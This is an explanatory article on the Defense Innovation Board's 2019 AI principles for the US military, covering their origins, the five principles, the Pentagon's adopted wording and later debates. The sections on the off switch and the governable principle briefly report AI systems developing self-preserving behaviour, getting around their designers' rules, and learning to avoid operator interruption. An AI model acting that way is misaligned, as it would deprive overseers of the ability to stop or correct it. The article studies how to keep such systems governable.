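# The Defense Innovation Board's 2019 AI Principles for the US Military

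## Why the Pentagon asked for AI principles and how the Board wrote them

The Defense Innovation Board is a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025). On 31 October 2019 it recommended five ethical principles for the US military's use of artificial intelligence (AI). Under these principles, the Pentagon's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Board set them out in an 11-page report, *AI Principles*, and explained them in a supporting document of more than 70 pages. The Pentagon adopted all five in February 2020, with different wording.

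### The Google protest and the 2018 strategy

In April 2017 Bob Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, founded Project Maven to bring machine learning into military intelligence. In the founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he told the team to start with drone video from the campaign against Islamic State and automate part of the analysts' work. The analysts had millions of hours of footage to review, and the Department of Defense wanted software that could detect 38 classes of objects in it.

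Google joined the project in September 2017 on an 18-month contract. The contract was initially worth $9 million, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). In April 2018 about 3,000 employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had already assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. In their letter, which Global News printed in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* (2018), the employees replied that the military could easily use it for those tasks once Google had delivered it. More than 4,000 people eventually signed, and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June Greene told her staff that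 Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, as Fortune reported in *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Six days later the company published its own AI principles, which ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance work.

Losing the technology industry's cooperation would have hurt the Pentagon more than losing a $9 million contract. Since the early 1980s, as the Board noted in its supporting document, much of the innovation in computing has come from private companies outside the traditional defence industry, and those companies hold the data, the intellectual property and most of the people needed to build AI. In *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, Klare (2019) linked the principles directly to the protest, saying that the Pentagon's leaders feared more resistance of the same kind and wanted to show that they took ethics seriously.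 He added that they were also responding, in a way, to public pressure for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Klare was writing for the Arms Control Association, a group with a position in this debate, but the Board's executive director, Joshua Marcuse, described the motive in similar terms. He told Defense One for *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019) that a published list would answer many of the concerns that partners and potential partners had raised. Marcuse said that the demand came from inside the Department, above all from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, with the support of Defense Secretary James Mattis.

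The protest was probably only part of the cause. The Pentagon completed a classified AI strategy in June 2018, the month Google withdrew, and published a summary in February 2019. In the summary, it promised to set out "guiding principles for using AI in a lawful and ethical manner" and made leadership in military ethics and AI safety one of five pillars. Also in June 2018, it founded the Joint AI Center to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces. Congress then required the Center's director, in the defence authorisation act for 2019, to help develop ethical and legal policies for AI in operations.

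Competition with China and Russia pushed the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly. Its strategy warned that a military that failed to do so would be left with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people", a passage quoted in Axios's *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019). The Board shared this concern, and its report cited China's public commitment to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Russian tests of AI systems in live combat. But the Board also used the rivalry to argue for ethics, reasoning that norms for military AI hardly existed yet and that early choices might decide whether they took a democratic or an authoritarian form. It therefore had to write principles that both engineers who distrusted the military and commanders who wanted AI quickly would accept.

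### The Board and the rules already in force

The Board was still new, having issued its first recommendations in October 2016. One of them, for a central AI organisation inside the Pentagon, anticipated the Joint AI Center, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. The Board's members came from companies and universities. Eric Schmidt, the chairman, had run Google and still advised its parent company, Alphabet; another member, Milo Medin, was a Google vice-president. So people with close ties to Google helped address a problem that Google's staff had created for the Pentagon. As a federal advisory committee, the Board must announce its public meetings in advance and speaks only for itself. Its recommendations are not binding, so the Department could accept, modify or reject the principles, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted after the vote.

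The Board built on the law of war, which already governed how American forces fight. This law consists of treaties, such as the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and customary rules. The principle of distinction requires forces to tell civilians from combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The other basic principles that the Pentagon recognises are necessity, humanity and honour. None of these rules depends on a particular technology, so they apply equally to missiles with and without AI.

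The law of war also binds people, not machines. In the Pentagon's interpretation, which the Board reprinted in its supporting document, the law does not require a weapon to determine whether its target is lawful. The person using the weapon must hold back when excessive harm is likely and take feasible precautions, which could include monitoring the system or building in a mechanism that switches it off after a certain time. The Board could therefore present human responsibility for AI as an existing obligation. But the law of war offers little guidance on software that screens personnel or predicts engine failures, and the Board found that the Department had no formal ethics framework for its non-combat work.

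The Pentagon's closest thing to an AI policy was Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, which covers autonomy in weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Directive does not ban these weapons, but they must allow for appropriate levels of human judgment, and some need approval from senior officials. Press accounts made the rule sound stricter than it was. Defense One, for example, wrote that a human being must have a veto over any action an autonomous system might take in combat, but the definition includes weapons that an operator can override as only one type within a larger class. The Directive also does not cover mines, unguided munitions or unarmed vehicles.

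The Board distinguished AI from autonomy. It defined AI as a variety of information-processing techniques used to perform a goal-oriented task, together with "the means to reason in the pursuit of that task". This definition covers both the hand-coded expert systems of earlier decades and machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data. Congress and the Pentagon had both compared AI with human intelligence in their definitions. The Board avoided the comparison, partly because a useful system may do things that no human can, such as sensing with sonar.

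Autonomy concerns what a system does without a person stepping in, whatever software it runs on, so AI and autonomy can exist without each other. Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two American anti-radar drones of the 1980s that never reached full deployment, had no AI but would count as autonomous weapons under the Directive. Sea Hunter, an uncrewed Navy vessel for tracking submarines, can use AI but carries no weapons, so it does not need the senior approval that the Directive requires. Most military AI was likely to be used in maintenance, logistics, medicine and intelligence analysis, which are even further outside the Directive's scope. A rule about autonomous weapons would have covered almost none of it, and the Board wrote its principles for both combat and non-combat systems.

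### Fifteen months of consultation

Brendan McCord, who led machine learning at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, announced the request at the Board's public meeting in Mountain View, California, on 11 July 2018. He hoped for principles later that year, according to C4ISRNET's *For DIUx the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018). By January 2019 the target was June, and the Board voted at the end of October. The work took 15 months according to the Board's report and 12 according to its supporting document. The dates fit the longer figure.

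Schmidt handed the task to the Board's Science and Technology Subcommittee. In August 2018 the Pentagon set up an informal working group to help the subcommittee, with members from about 25 organisations, including the armed services, their lawyers and the Joint AI Center. Officials from partner countries also took part in the group, which met 13 times.

The Board also planned three rounds of meetings at universities, each with a closed session for invited experts and an open one for the public. The first expert session took place at Harvard on 22 January 2019. The Board never held the public session there because federal advisory committees must announce public meetings in the Federal Register, and a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes it. At Carnegie Mellon, the experts met on 13 March and the public on 14 March. At Stanford, the public session was on 25 April, and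 so many experts wanted to attend the closed session the next day that the Board split them into two groups.

The Board heard from people with a wide range of views. They included the AI researchers Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. John Allen, a retired general, also took part, as did Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, and Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Michael McQuade, the Board member who led the project, told the audience at the final meeting that the Board had heard even from people who think no use of AI is ethical.

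The Board stated that participants and their employers did not necessarily endorse the principles, and some participants asked it to withhold their names. Lucy Suchman, a sociologist and one of the listed participants, later said she worried that the principles were something of an "ethics-washing" project, as PBS News Hour reported in *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*.

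Drafting began after these sessions. The Board had brought in Heather Roff, a scholar of AI and ethics, as an outside expert. She surveyed existing sets of AI principles with Board members and staff, then wrote the supporting document with members of the subcommittee. They cut 25 draft principles to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check*.

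The Board tested the draft in a classified "red team" session, where participants look for weaknesses in a plan, and in a table-top exercise built on realistic policy scenarios and current intelligence. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials also came to "cross-examine" it. They warned of operational problems that the principles might make worse, and the Board revised the text to avoid compromising "mission effectiveness". External reviewers also read the supporting document, but most of the academics and campaigners had spoken before there was a draft for them to question.

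The Board heard from more than 100 experts inside and outside government and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It is hard to trace how far any of this changed the text, because the expert sessions were closed. Klare matched each principle to a worry that participants had raised. He linked equity, for example, to the fear of bias in software that identifies targets. His own organisation made a more specific request, that autonomous systems shut down automatically if they lose contact with their operators, but the five principles contain no such rule.

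### A late change to the off switch

The Board met at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. Twelve members took part, five of them by telephone, and 477 people had registered to attend or followed online. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) allot half an hour to the AI principles, and most of the recorded debate was about the "off switch question", which concerned the fifth principle, governable.

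The draft called for AI systems that could detect and avoid unintended harm and "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that showed unintended escalatory or other behaviour. Read literally, this left the AI system itself to do the switching-off and did not mention a person. Danny Hillis, a computer designer who joined by telephone, objected. He said that AI systems can develop behaviour their designers did not predict, some of it "kind of self-preserving", and that in his own work they had found tricky ways around the rules he set. Medin thought the draft already allowed for a human to step in, but he told reporters afterwards that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there", according to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019).

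The members changed the phrase to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" and approved all five principles unanimously. The change came so late that Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* still used the old wording.

The wording on the switch required less than Hillis's objection might suggest. Medin explained that the safeguard could be ordinary software with fixed rules, or hardware that makes certain actions physically impossible, like the gear that stopped old fighter planes from shooting their own propellers. McQuade said the text didn't specify whether a person, a conventional program or another AI should control the switch. The final wording mentions human beings, but an automatic cut-off with no one watching would satisfy it.

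## What the five principles require

Each principle is a single sentence, and most of the detail is in the supporting document. The Defense Innovation Board used that document to explain what the Pentagon would have to do to meet each principle, and to admit where nobody yet knew how. The Board did not rank the principles, but it warned that they would apply differently from one use to the next and that one might override another in some contexts.

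### Responsible

The first principle requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" over AI systems and to remain responsible for them, from development through to outcomes. The Board held people responsible because it regarded AI systems as tools with no legal or moral agency. But it may be hard to tell when a system with machine-learned parts is failing or is operating outside its domain of use (the tasks and conditions for which engineers designed and tested it). The Board therefore wanted clear lines of accountability, arranged in three layers.

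The first layer consists of the people who set a system's requirements, design it, buy it, test it and train its users. Their authority often overlaps, and organisations tend to trace responsibility only after something has gone wrong. The Board wanted vendors, programme managers and the Department's leaders to agree at the start on who is responsible for what. It also noted that the government protects some defence suppliers from liability when their products harm third parties, which may encourage those suppliers to take more risks in development.

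The second layer is commanders and operators in combat. The law of war and the rules of engagement already bind them, but the military can hold them responsible for an AI system only if they know enough about it. Here the Board borrowed from theories of consent, in which an act must be voluntary, intentional and informed. A commander who orders the use of an AI system needs training, working communications, information on how the system behaves and an understanding of the situation around it. The third layer applies after the fighting. The military can discipline its members for violations, and the United States as a state is responsible for any internationally wrongful act by its forces, whether or not they used AI.

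The Board took the word "appropriate" from Directive 3000.09 and did not specify what level of human judgment it requires. It quoted the American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which had argued in 2016 that no single level suits every weapon. The right level depends, for example, on what the weapon does, how the operator interacts with it and how close civilians are. Some flexibility is hard to avoid in a rule that covers both missiles and logistics software. But this flexibility also leaves no test for deciding whether a particular system complies, and the word "appropriate" is still disputed.

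The Board was more specific about speed. Decision makers need "off-ramps", or ways to step back from a confrontation. These are usually political or diplomatic and take time, and AI systems reacting to an adversary's systems may not leave enough. The Board compared the problem to a stock market crash, where regulators use "circuit breakers" to halt trading when prices hit a set threshold. Military equivalents might include limits on the force a system may use, separation between AI cyber systems, or several layers of authorisation. The Board offered these as options, and the principle does not require any of them.

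### Equitable

The second principle requires deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people. AI researchers usually call this fairness. The Board avoided that word because of a Pentagon mantra that fights should not be fair, because an unfair advantage over an adversary may deter a war. It chose "equitable" instead, which drew objections in 2026. The Board expected the principle to matter more outside combat than in it, since the military intends to harm its adversaries where law and ethics allow.

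The Board's main example was an automated tool that Idaho used to allocate disability benefits under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2016 a judge ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that Idaho's programme arbitrarily deprived people of their property rights and violated due process. The state had not told recipients how the formula worked, and an examination found flawed data, statistical errors and disproportionate results for different groups. The Board conceded that the tool might have been a simple formula rather than AI. The comparison still holds because the Pentagon's personnel tools would rely on the same kind of historical data.

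The Board recommended checks on where data comes from, training for users, protection against security breaches and clear notice of when the Pentagon will stop using someone's personal data. It also said personnel should be able to dispute a tool's evaluation of them, especially if the tool is predictive, since superiors might treat people unfairly over something they have not done. The Board was less definite about privacy. Hiding demographic information can help a system treat similar cases alike, but protected groups sometimes need separate consideration, and the Board gave no rule for choosing between the two.

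The principle on bias covers only unintended bias, because the Board considered some bias desirable. It wanted targeting systems "appropriately biased" towards finding enemy combatants and away from harming civilians. It added in a footnote that no AI system is neutral, because someone has to choose its data, algorithms and measures of success. The Pentagon therefore has to decide which biases it wants before it can look for the others.

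### Traceable

The third principle concerns what technical experts know about a system and what records they can check. The Board wanted the Pentagon to obtain the design documents and data sources during development, and it recommended "datasheets for datasets", an idea from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators record how and when they collected the data, whom or what it samples, how they cleaned and labelled it, and which uses they intended. They can also suggest an expiry date for the dataset. Model cards provide similar documentation for trained models.

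Records become harder to keep once a system is in use, particularly if it keeps learning from new data that no one can fully trace. For these systems the Board suggested automatic probing, in which software regularly feeds the system hypothetical cases and stores the answers. A change in the answers may reveal bias or show that conditions in the field no longer match the training data. The Board also proposed reviews after each deployment, but these need stored data, and small devices carried into combat may lack the space or power to store much.

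Finally, the Board wanted logs of who used a system and for what purpose, partly to catch people using a model for a task it was not built for. These logs also support the first principle by connecting each use to a person. None of these records would explain why a model gave a particular answer. The Board discussed explainable AI under reliability, as one possible way to check a system and earn its users' trust.

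### Reliable

Under the fourth principle, every system needs an explicit domain of use, and the Pentagon must test its safety, security and robustness within that domain throughout the system's life. The Pentagon has long tested complicated machines through verification, which compares a system with its specification, and validation, which checks that it meets the user's need in the most realistic conditions available.

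Both methods assume that the system will behave in the field as it did on the test range. A system that keeps learning may not, because its behaviour can change after testing ends. Its domain of use may even be hard to define. The Board concluded that part of the verification would have to happen within the system while it runs, and that this could have "substantial policy implications" for weapons that need a formal review. Freezing a model before deployment makes the problem easier but does not remove it, because updating the model later with new data creates a new model. Errors can then build up unless someone checks both the data and the new model.

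Predictive tools are also difficult to test, because there may be no known right answer to compare with the output. AI systems used in combination can interact in more ways than anyone can test or simulate, and the Board wrote that adequate testing of these combinations "may in fact be impossible".

It had also asked the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to assess the Pentagon's ability to test AI. MITRE found that the Department lacked tools for validating machine-learning models and that many AI projects had little or no testing support. Commercial testing methods could meet only part of this need. For example, companies often test new models on live users, but doing this in a war would expose troops to unnecessary risk.

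The Board proposed more simulation, new test designs, attacks by friendly "red teams" and written records of every assumption. It also wanted the level of assurance to depend on the stakes, and suggested that a system might need none if no one's life, well-being or property is at risk. This is sensible, but it does not fit the wording of the principle, which requires testing and assurance for all of the Pentagon's AI systems.

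### Governable

The fifth principle is based on the expectation that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways. Systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and there should be a way to disengage or deactivate them. "Harm" is broader here than in the second principle because it includes damage to the military's own communications, infrastructure and ability to make decisions.

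The Board asked designers first to classify the ways a system could fail. An enemy might manipulate it, an influence missing from the model might affect it, it might modify itself, or it might fail because of how people work with it. Designers should then build in ways to isolate or interrupt the system. The Board accepted that interactions are too fast and numerous for people to supervise every action, so in high-risk uses a system should detect when it has left its domain of use. It could then ask a human operator for guidance or stop.

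Interrupting a system that learns is difficult because the interruption can affect what it learns. In reinforcement learning, for example, software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and it might learn to avoid situations in which operators step in. The Board called safe interruption "no easy task", while citing work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that such software can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions, and later research that extended the result to several agents at once.

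The Board did not require that every system can be switched off completely. It explained in a footnote that the Pentagon already has weapons without AI that it cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter rule for AI could constrain the Pentagon. This is a fair point about a missile with AI in its guidance system, but it is weaker for a system that, unlike an artillery shell, can change its behaviour after launch. The Board partly conceded this, writing in the same footnote that fears of AI systems learning to disobey commands "are not unreasonable".

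### The promotion tool

In another footnote, the Board considered a machine-learning tool that helps the armed services select people for promotion. The Pentagon leaders who approved this approach expected it to benefit service members, but a tool that learned from biased records might preserve the status quo they wanted to change. The Board also mentioned a recruitment model that Amazon had abandoned. Amazon had trained it on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and it favoured men.

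The Board used the example only for the equitable principle, which would require the services to check the old records for bias and let people challenge their scores, but the other four principles also apply. The responsible principle would require named officials to answer for what the tool counts as merit, and the people deciding promotions to understand the tool well enough to overrule it. For traceability, a datasheet would record which years and branches the data covers. Testers could also submit invented files that are identical except for the candidate's sex and compare the scores.

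Reliability is harder to meet because a tool tested on army captains has not been shown to work for navy engineers, and the services never find out how the people they passed over would have performed. Governability is easier because the services can suspend the tool and decide without it if the scores begin to look wrong.

People whom target recognition software misidentifies cannot appeal, and some of the software's bias is intentional. A commander may rely on the software as she might rely on aerial reconnaissance, but her legal duties stay the same, and she has to allow for mistakes that a person would not make. The Board noted, for example, that image classifiers have confused a turtle with a rifle.

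Testing is also harder because the Pentagon does not control the places where it fights. It may lack relevant training data, and an enemy can try to deceive the system. If a weapon has built-in target recognition, operators may have only seconds to stop it, or no way to stop it after launch.

### What changed in the adopted text

On 24 February 2020 the Pentagon announced that it had adopted the principles. The table compares the Board's text with the adopted text in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

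| Principle | Board's text, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | "should" | "will" | Turns advice into a commitment |
| Responsible | "Human beings" | "DoD personnel" | Covers the Department's own people but no longer expressly covers contractors |
| Responsible | Responsibility includes "outcomes" | "outcomes" removed, "care" added | Puts more weight on how people act and less on the results |
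| Equitable | "avoid" unintended bias | "minimize" unintended bias | Accepts that some bias will remain |
| Equitable | Bias that would harm people | Any unintended bias | Widens the principle |
| Traceable | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" | Can include commanders, operators and lawyers |
| Traceable | A sufficiently advanced engineering discipline | Development and deployment of the AI itself | Applies more directly to individual systems |
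| Reliable | "domain of use" | "uses" | Refers less clearly to the conditions of use |
| Reliable | "robustness" | "effectiveness" | Shifts attention from coping with changed conditions to achieving the purpose |
| Governable | "harm or disruption" | "consequences" | Widens what a system must detect and avoid |
| Governable | "human or automated" disengagement or deactivation | "human or automated" removed | Leaves open who or what operates the switch |
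| Governable | "escalatory or other behavior" | "behavior" | Still covers escalation but no longer singles it out |

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint AI Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers adapting the language to the Department. He said the new text kept the "spirit and intent" of the Board's, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. He also said it went further in places, and gave "relevant personnel" as his example. That change did go further, because the Board's third principle mentioned only technical experts, although its supporting document said that commanders, operators and legal advisers need to understand the technology under their authority.

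The change from "avoid" to "minimize" is also easy to defend, because the Board held that no system is free of bias. Removing "outcomes" is a greater loss. The Board wanted people to be responsible for what an AI system does as well as for how they built and used it. The adopted text does not commit the Pentagon to that, although the law of war still applies.

The adopted text of the fifth principle undid the Board's last-minute compromise and nearly restored the draft that Nextgov had printed. The practical difference may be small, because the compromise had not required a human either. Shanahan took the adopted text to mean that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system, PBS News Hour reported. The word "escalatory" had mattered especially to arms control advocates. Klare had linked the fifth principle to commanders' ability to prevent unintended escalation in a crisis,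 particularly a nuclear one.

### The twelve recommendations

The Defense Innovation Board also made twelve recommendations, which it intended to be useful whatever wording the Pentagon chose. It assigned each one to an office or group of offices, but set no budgets and almost no dates.

Four of the Board's recommendations dealt with institutions. The Joint AI Center would advise the Secretary of Defense on how to issue the principles as lasting policy, and later assess whether the Department was following them. The Deputy Secretary would set up a senior steering committee to keep AI projects consistent with the principles. The Center would also hold an annual conference on AI safety, security and robustness, with people from outside the Department.

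Another four recommendations dealt with research. The Board wanted the Pentagon's research office and the services' laboratories to develop AI engineering as a discipline. It also wanted the research office to fund work on making AI results reproducible and to start a programme at several universities on safety, security and robustness. The Pentagon's policy office and its Office of Net Assessment would study how AI affects deterrence and escalation, including mutually beneficial commitments between countries.

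The Board asked for benchmarks that measure AI systems against human performance and other standards, and for better test procedures, with new infrastructure where necessary. It also wanted every service, command and agency to teach AI skills to everyone from junior personnel to senior leaders, starting early in their careers.

The Board also recommended that the Joint AI Center classify the military's uses of AI by their ethical, safety and legal risks. The Pentagon could then adopt mature technology quickly where the risks were low, and examine new or dangerous uses more closely. Much of the supporting document depends on such a classification, because the Board repeatedly tied the amount of testing, supervision and human judgment to the stakes without defining levels of risk.

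## Three judgements of the principles: sound, too weak, or an obstacle

The Defense Innovation Board and the officials who adopted its principles thought the principles would make military AI work better, while arms control advocates thought they would restrain nobody. In January 2026 the Pentagon's leadership judged that policies of this kind slow the armed forces down.

### Ethics as part of engineering

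The Defense Innovation Board's supporting document called the view of ethics as a late-stage constraint on innovation "historically and practically false". The Board considered the Pentagon's habits of testing its systems and following regulations to be ethical practices already, even if they weren't called that. An engineer who has to define what a system is for, test it for that use and record where its data came from will also find more of its faults before troops rely on it.

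In its shorter report, the Board compared AI with older kinds of engineering. People built bridges and buildings before civil engineering was a discipline, and many accidents followed. The profession later developed an ethical culture by holding members to standards of technical excellence. The Board thought AI was at a similar early stage, and it wanted serious discussion of military norms "long before there has been an incident". As evidence that the Pentagon could manage this, it cited the US Navy's nuclear-powered warships, which had travelled more than 162 million miles over five decades without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or marine life.

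The Board also stressed that it was asking the military to give up little. It based the principles on the Pentagon's existing legal and ethical commitments and wrote that it did not intend the principles to restrict the Pentagon's capabilities.

Shanahan, the Joint AI Center's director, put more weight on trust. In February 2020 he said the principles were helping to win back the technology industry, where "there was a thirst for having this discussion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military adopts new ethics principles for using AI in war*. He suggested that Project Maven might have gone differently if the Pentagon had had such principles three years earlier and been open about its aims. He also expected them to help the United States keep its technological lead over China and Russia, which he thought paid little attention to ethics. The Board expected trust to matter inside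 the forces as well, and hoped other countries would make similar commitments.

Some outsiders agreed, with conditions. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, told the Associated Press that adopting the principles was a good first step and might lead other countries to take the subject more seriously. But she said the military still had to show that it could critically evaluate the huge quantities of data AI systems use, and their cybersecurity risks. In *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), the think tank CNAS called the principles a milestone, and added that their effect would depend on strong leadership from the Joint AI Center, support from senior officers and more technical expertise.

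The nuclear comparison shows that the Pentagon can build a culture of safety around a dangerous machine, but it is weaker than it looks because a reactor does not learn new behaviour at sea. Some software does, and the Board itself considered traditional testing insufficient for it. The evidence on trust is also thin. It comes mostly from Shanahan, who was promoting the principles, and other companies had already replaced Google on Maven by the time the Pentagon adopted the principles.

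Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* found common ground between the Pentagon and its critics, since neither wants weapons that run out of control. They do agree about malfunctions, but the critics were at least as worried about autonomous weapons that work as designed.

### Few prohibitions, and none on autonomous weapons

The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) objected that the adopted text put no restrictions on how the military could use AI in warfare, gave no method for reducing bias, and did not mention lethal autonomous weapons, despite growing calls to ban them. Lucy Suchman, who had taken part in the Board's consultation, objected to the word "appropriate", which she told the Associated Press "is open to a lot of interpretations".

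Klare was milder. He thought the Board had sought a "middle course" that would allow the military to use more AI while reassuring sceptics that it could do so humanely. His organisation, the Arms Control Association, had asked the Board to ensure human control over all weapons systems, but the Board did not recommend this.

The critics are right about autonomous weapons. The five principles left American policy on them unchanged, and the government had never hidden that policy. In April 2016 governments met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of arms. Speaking for the American delegation, Meier (2016) explained in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* that Directive 3000.09 "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of such weapons.

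They are also right that the principles have no means of enforcement of their own. The adopted text says "will", but its five sentences set no penalty or deadline and give no official the power to stop a project. Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) reported that senior Pentagon officials conceded on the day of the announcement that much work remained on implementation.

Shanahan answered that the breadth was intentional. Specific restrictions could become outdated and leave the military handcuffed, he said, because "Tech adapts. Tech evolves." This is a reasonable defence of principles that have to cover both aircraft maintenance and target recognition, but it explains less well why the Pentagon could not have added firmer rules for the most dangerous uses.

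The charge of vagueness also applies to some principles more than others. It is much harder to say what would fail the first principle than the fourth, which a system plainly fails if it has no defined use or if nobody has tested it for that use.

### "Appropriate" judgment or "meaningful" control

The complaint about "appropriate" is seven years older than the Board's report. In November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, a post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, pointed out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" left a lot open to interpretation.

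The United States gave its fullest defence of the word "appropriate" at the 2016 talks, in a statement that the Board later quoted at length. The delegation admitted that some people might find the word overly vague, but said there was no "one-size-fits-all" level of human judgment. The right level would depend, among other things, on the kind of risk, the mission's objective and how much conditions might change during the operation, and new technology could change it.

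The researchers Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani give an example in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). A defensive system that shoots down drones in a high-threat area may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition circling over a crowded city in search of a target. A rule strict enough for the munition might make the defensive system too slow to work.

The main alternative is "meaningful human control". Campaigners have made a moral case for it as well as a legal one. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) argues that killing requires "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation, and that this would be very difficult for a machine however much data it could process. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the meeting that by April 2018 virtually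 all the states at the talks had said that humans must keep control over the use of force. Some added a word such as "meaningful", "effective" or indeed "appropriate" to emphasise that the control should be real.

The choice between "judgment" and "control" may therefore matter more than the adjective used with either word. A person controls an attack while it is happening, or at least with that attack in view, but can exercise judgment much earlier, for example when deciding to send a weapon into an area where it will find its own targets. Meier preferred "judgment" for roughly this reason, arguing that the relationship between human and machine runs through a weapon's whole development and use, not only the decision to engage a target. The campaign group Article 36, by contrast, called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". Reaching Critical Will, which observed the talks,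 wrote in its *CCW Report* that it was unclear how much human judgment the United States thought necessary for an individual attack to be permissible.

"Meaningful" has problems of its own. Meier called the phrase subjective and hard to understand, and its supporters partly agreed. Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control*, a briefing paper for the 2016 talks, leaves its boundaries to negotiation. States would have to settle whether the control applies to the weapon or to the wider situation, how much of it engineers could program into the machine, and whether to treat the limited control in existing weapons as a guide. Heather Roff later helped write the Board's supporting document, and the Board cited this paper for its layered account of responsibility, though it kept the Pentagon's word instead of "meaningful".

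The roboticist Noel Sharkey was more specific than either phrase, grading human control by level and ruling some levels out. In *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) rejected arrangements in which the computer picks a target and a person merely approves it, because people tend to trust the computer and stop looking for contrary evidence. He cited an experiment with software for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators working this way became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. He also rejected systems that attack unless someone vetoes the attack within a short time.

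Sharkey's scheme shows a gap in the American argument. A minimum level of judgment may be possible even if no single level suits every weapon. A minimum that banned short veto times might exclude defensive weapons that have only seconds to react, unless it made an exception for them. But the Board never discussed what a minimum would look like, and called the existing wording "a standard to continue using".

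Mako and Al-Thani, who set out the American case sympathetically, think the war in Gaza casts doubt on it. They write that Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets, with a reported error rate of 10 per cent, and that operators often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. They acknowledge that American doctrine differs markedly from Israel's. The example also poses a problem for critics of the American case, because a person did approve the strikes, and that approval might have satisfied a rule that merely required human control.

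The two sides have not moved much closer. In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute. The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The adopted text of the first principle also pairs the words judgement and care.

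### Hegseth's case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the opposite complaint in a six-page AI strategy dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that the side that learns fastest will win. In his view, commercial models improve so quickly that the Pentagon cannot work with ones that are months or years old. It should give operators current ones, collect feedback within days and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. He concluded that the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system pursues the goals people intend for it.

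Three days later Hegseth defended the strategy at SpaceX's base in Texas. The Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, shows that he mainly criticised committees. He said the Pentagon had added layers of them that "coordinated but never decided" and had started endless projects with no accountable owner. It was running "a peacetime science fair", he said, while its potential adversaries ran a wartime arms race. On this view, caution also harms troops, because they go without equipment that could have helped them.

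The strategy's orders follow from this argument. Hegseth wanted suppliers' latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", rules that Congress has not written into law. He told the board to look for blockers in areas including testing and certification.

He then redefined "Responsible AI" under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". He barred the Pentagon from using models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, or models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. He gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The contract requirement led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. He also ordered officials to bring all existing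 AI policy guidance into line with the memo. In the speech he described responsible AI as truthful AI that the Department uses securely and within the law.

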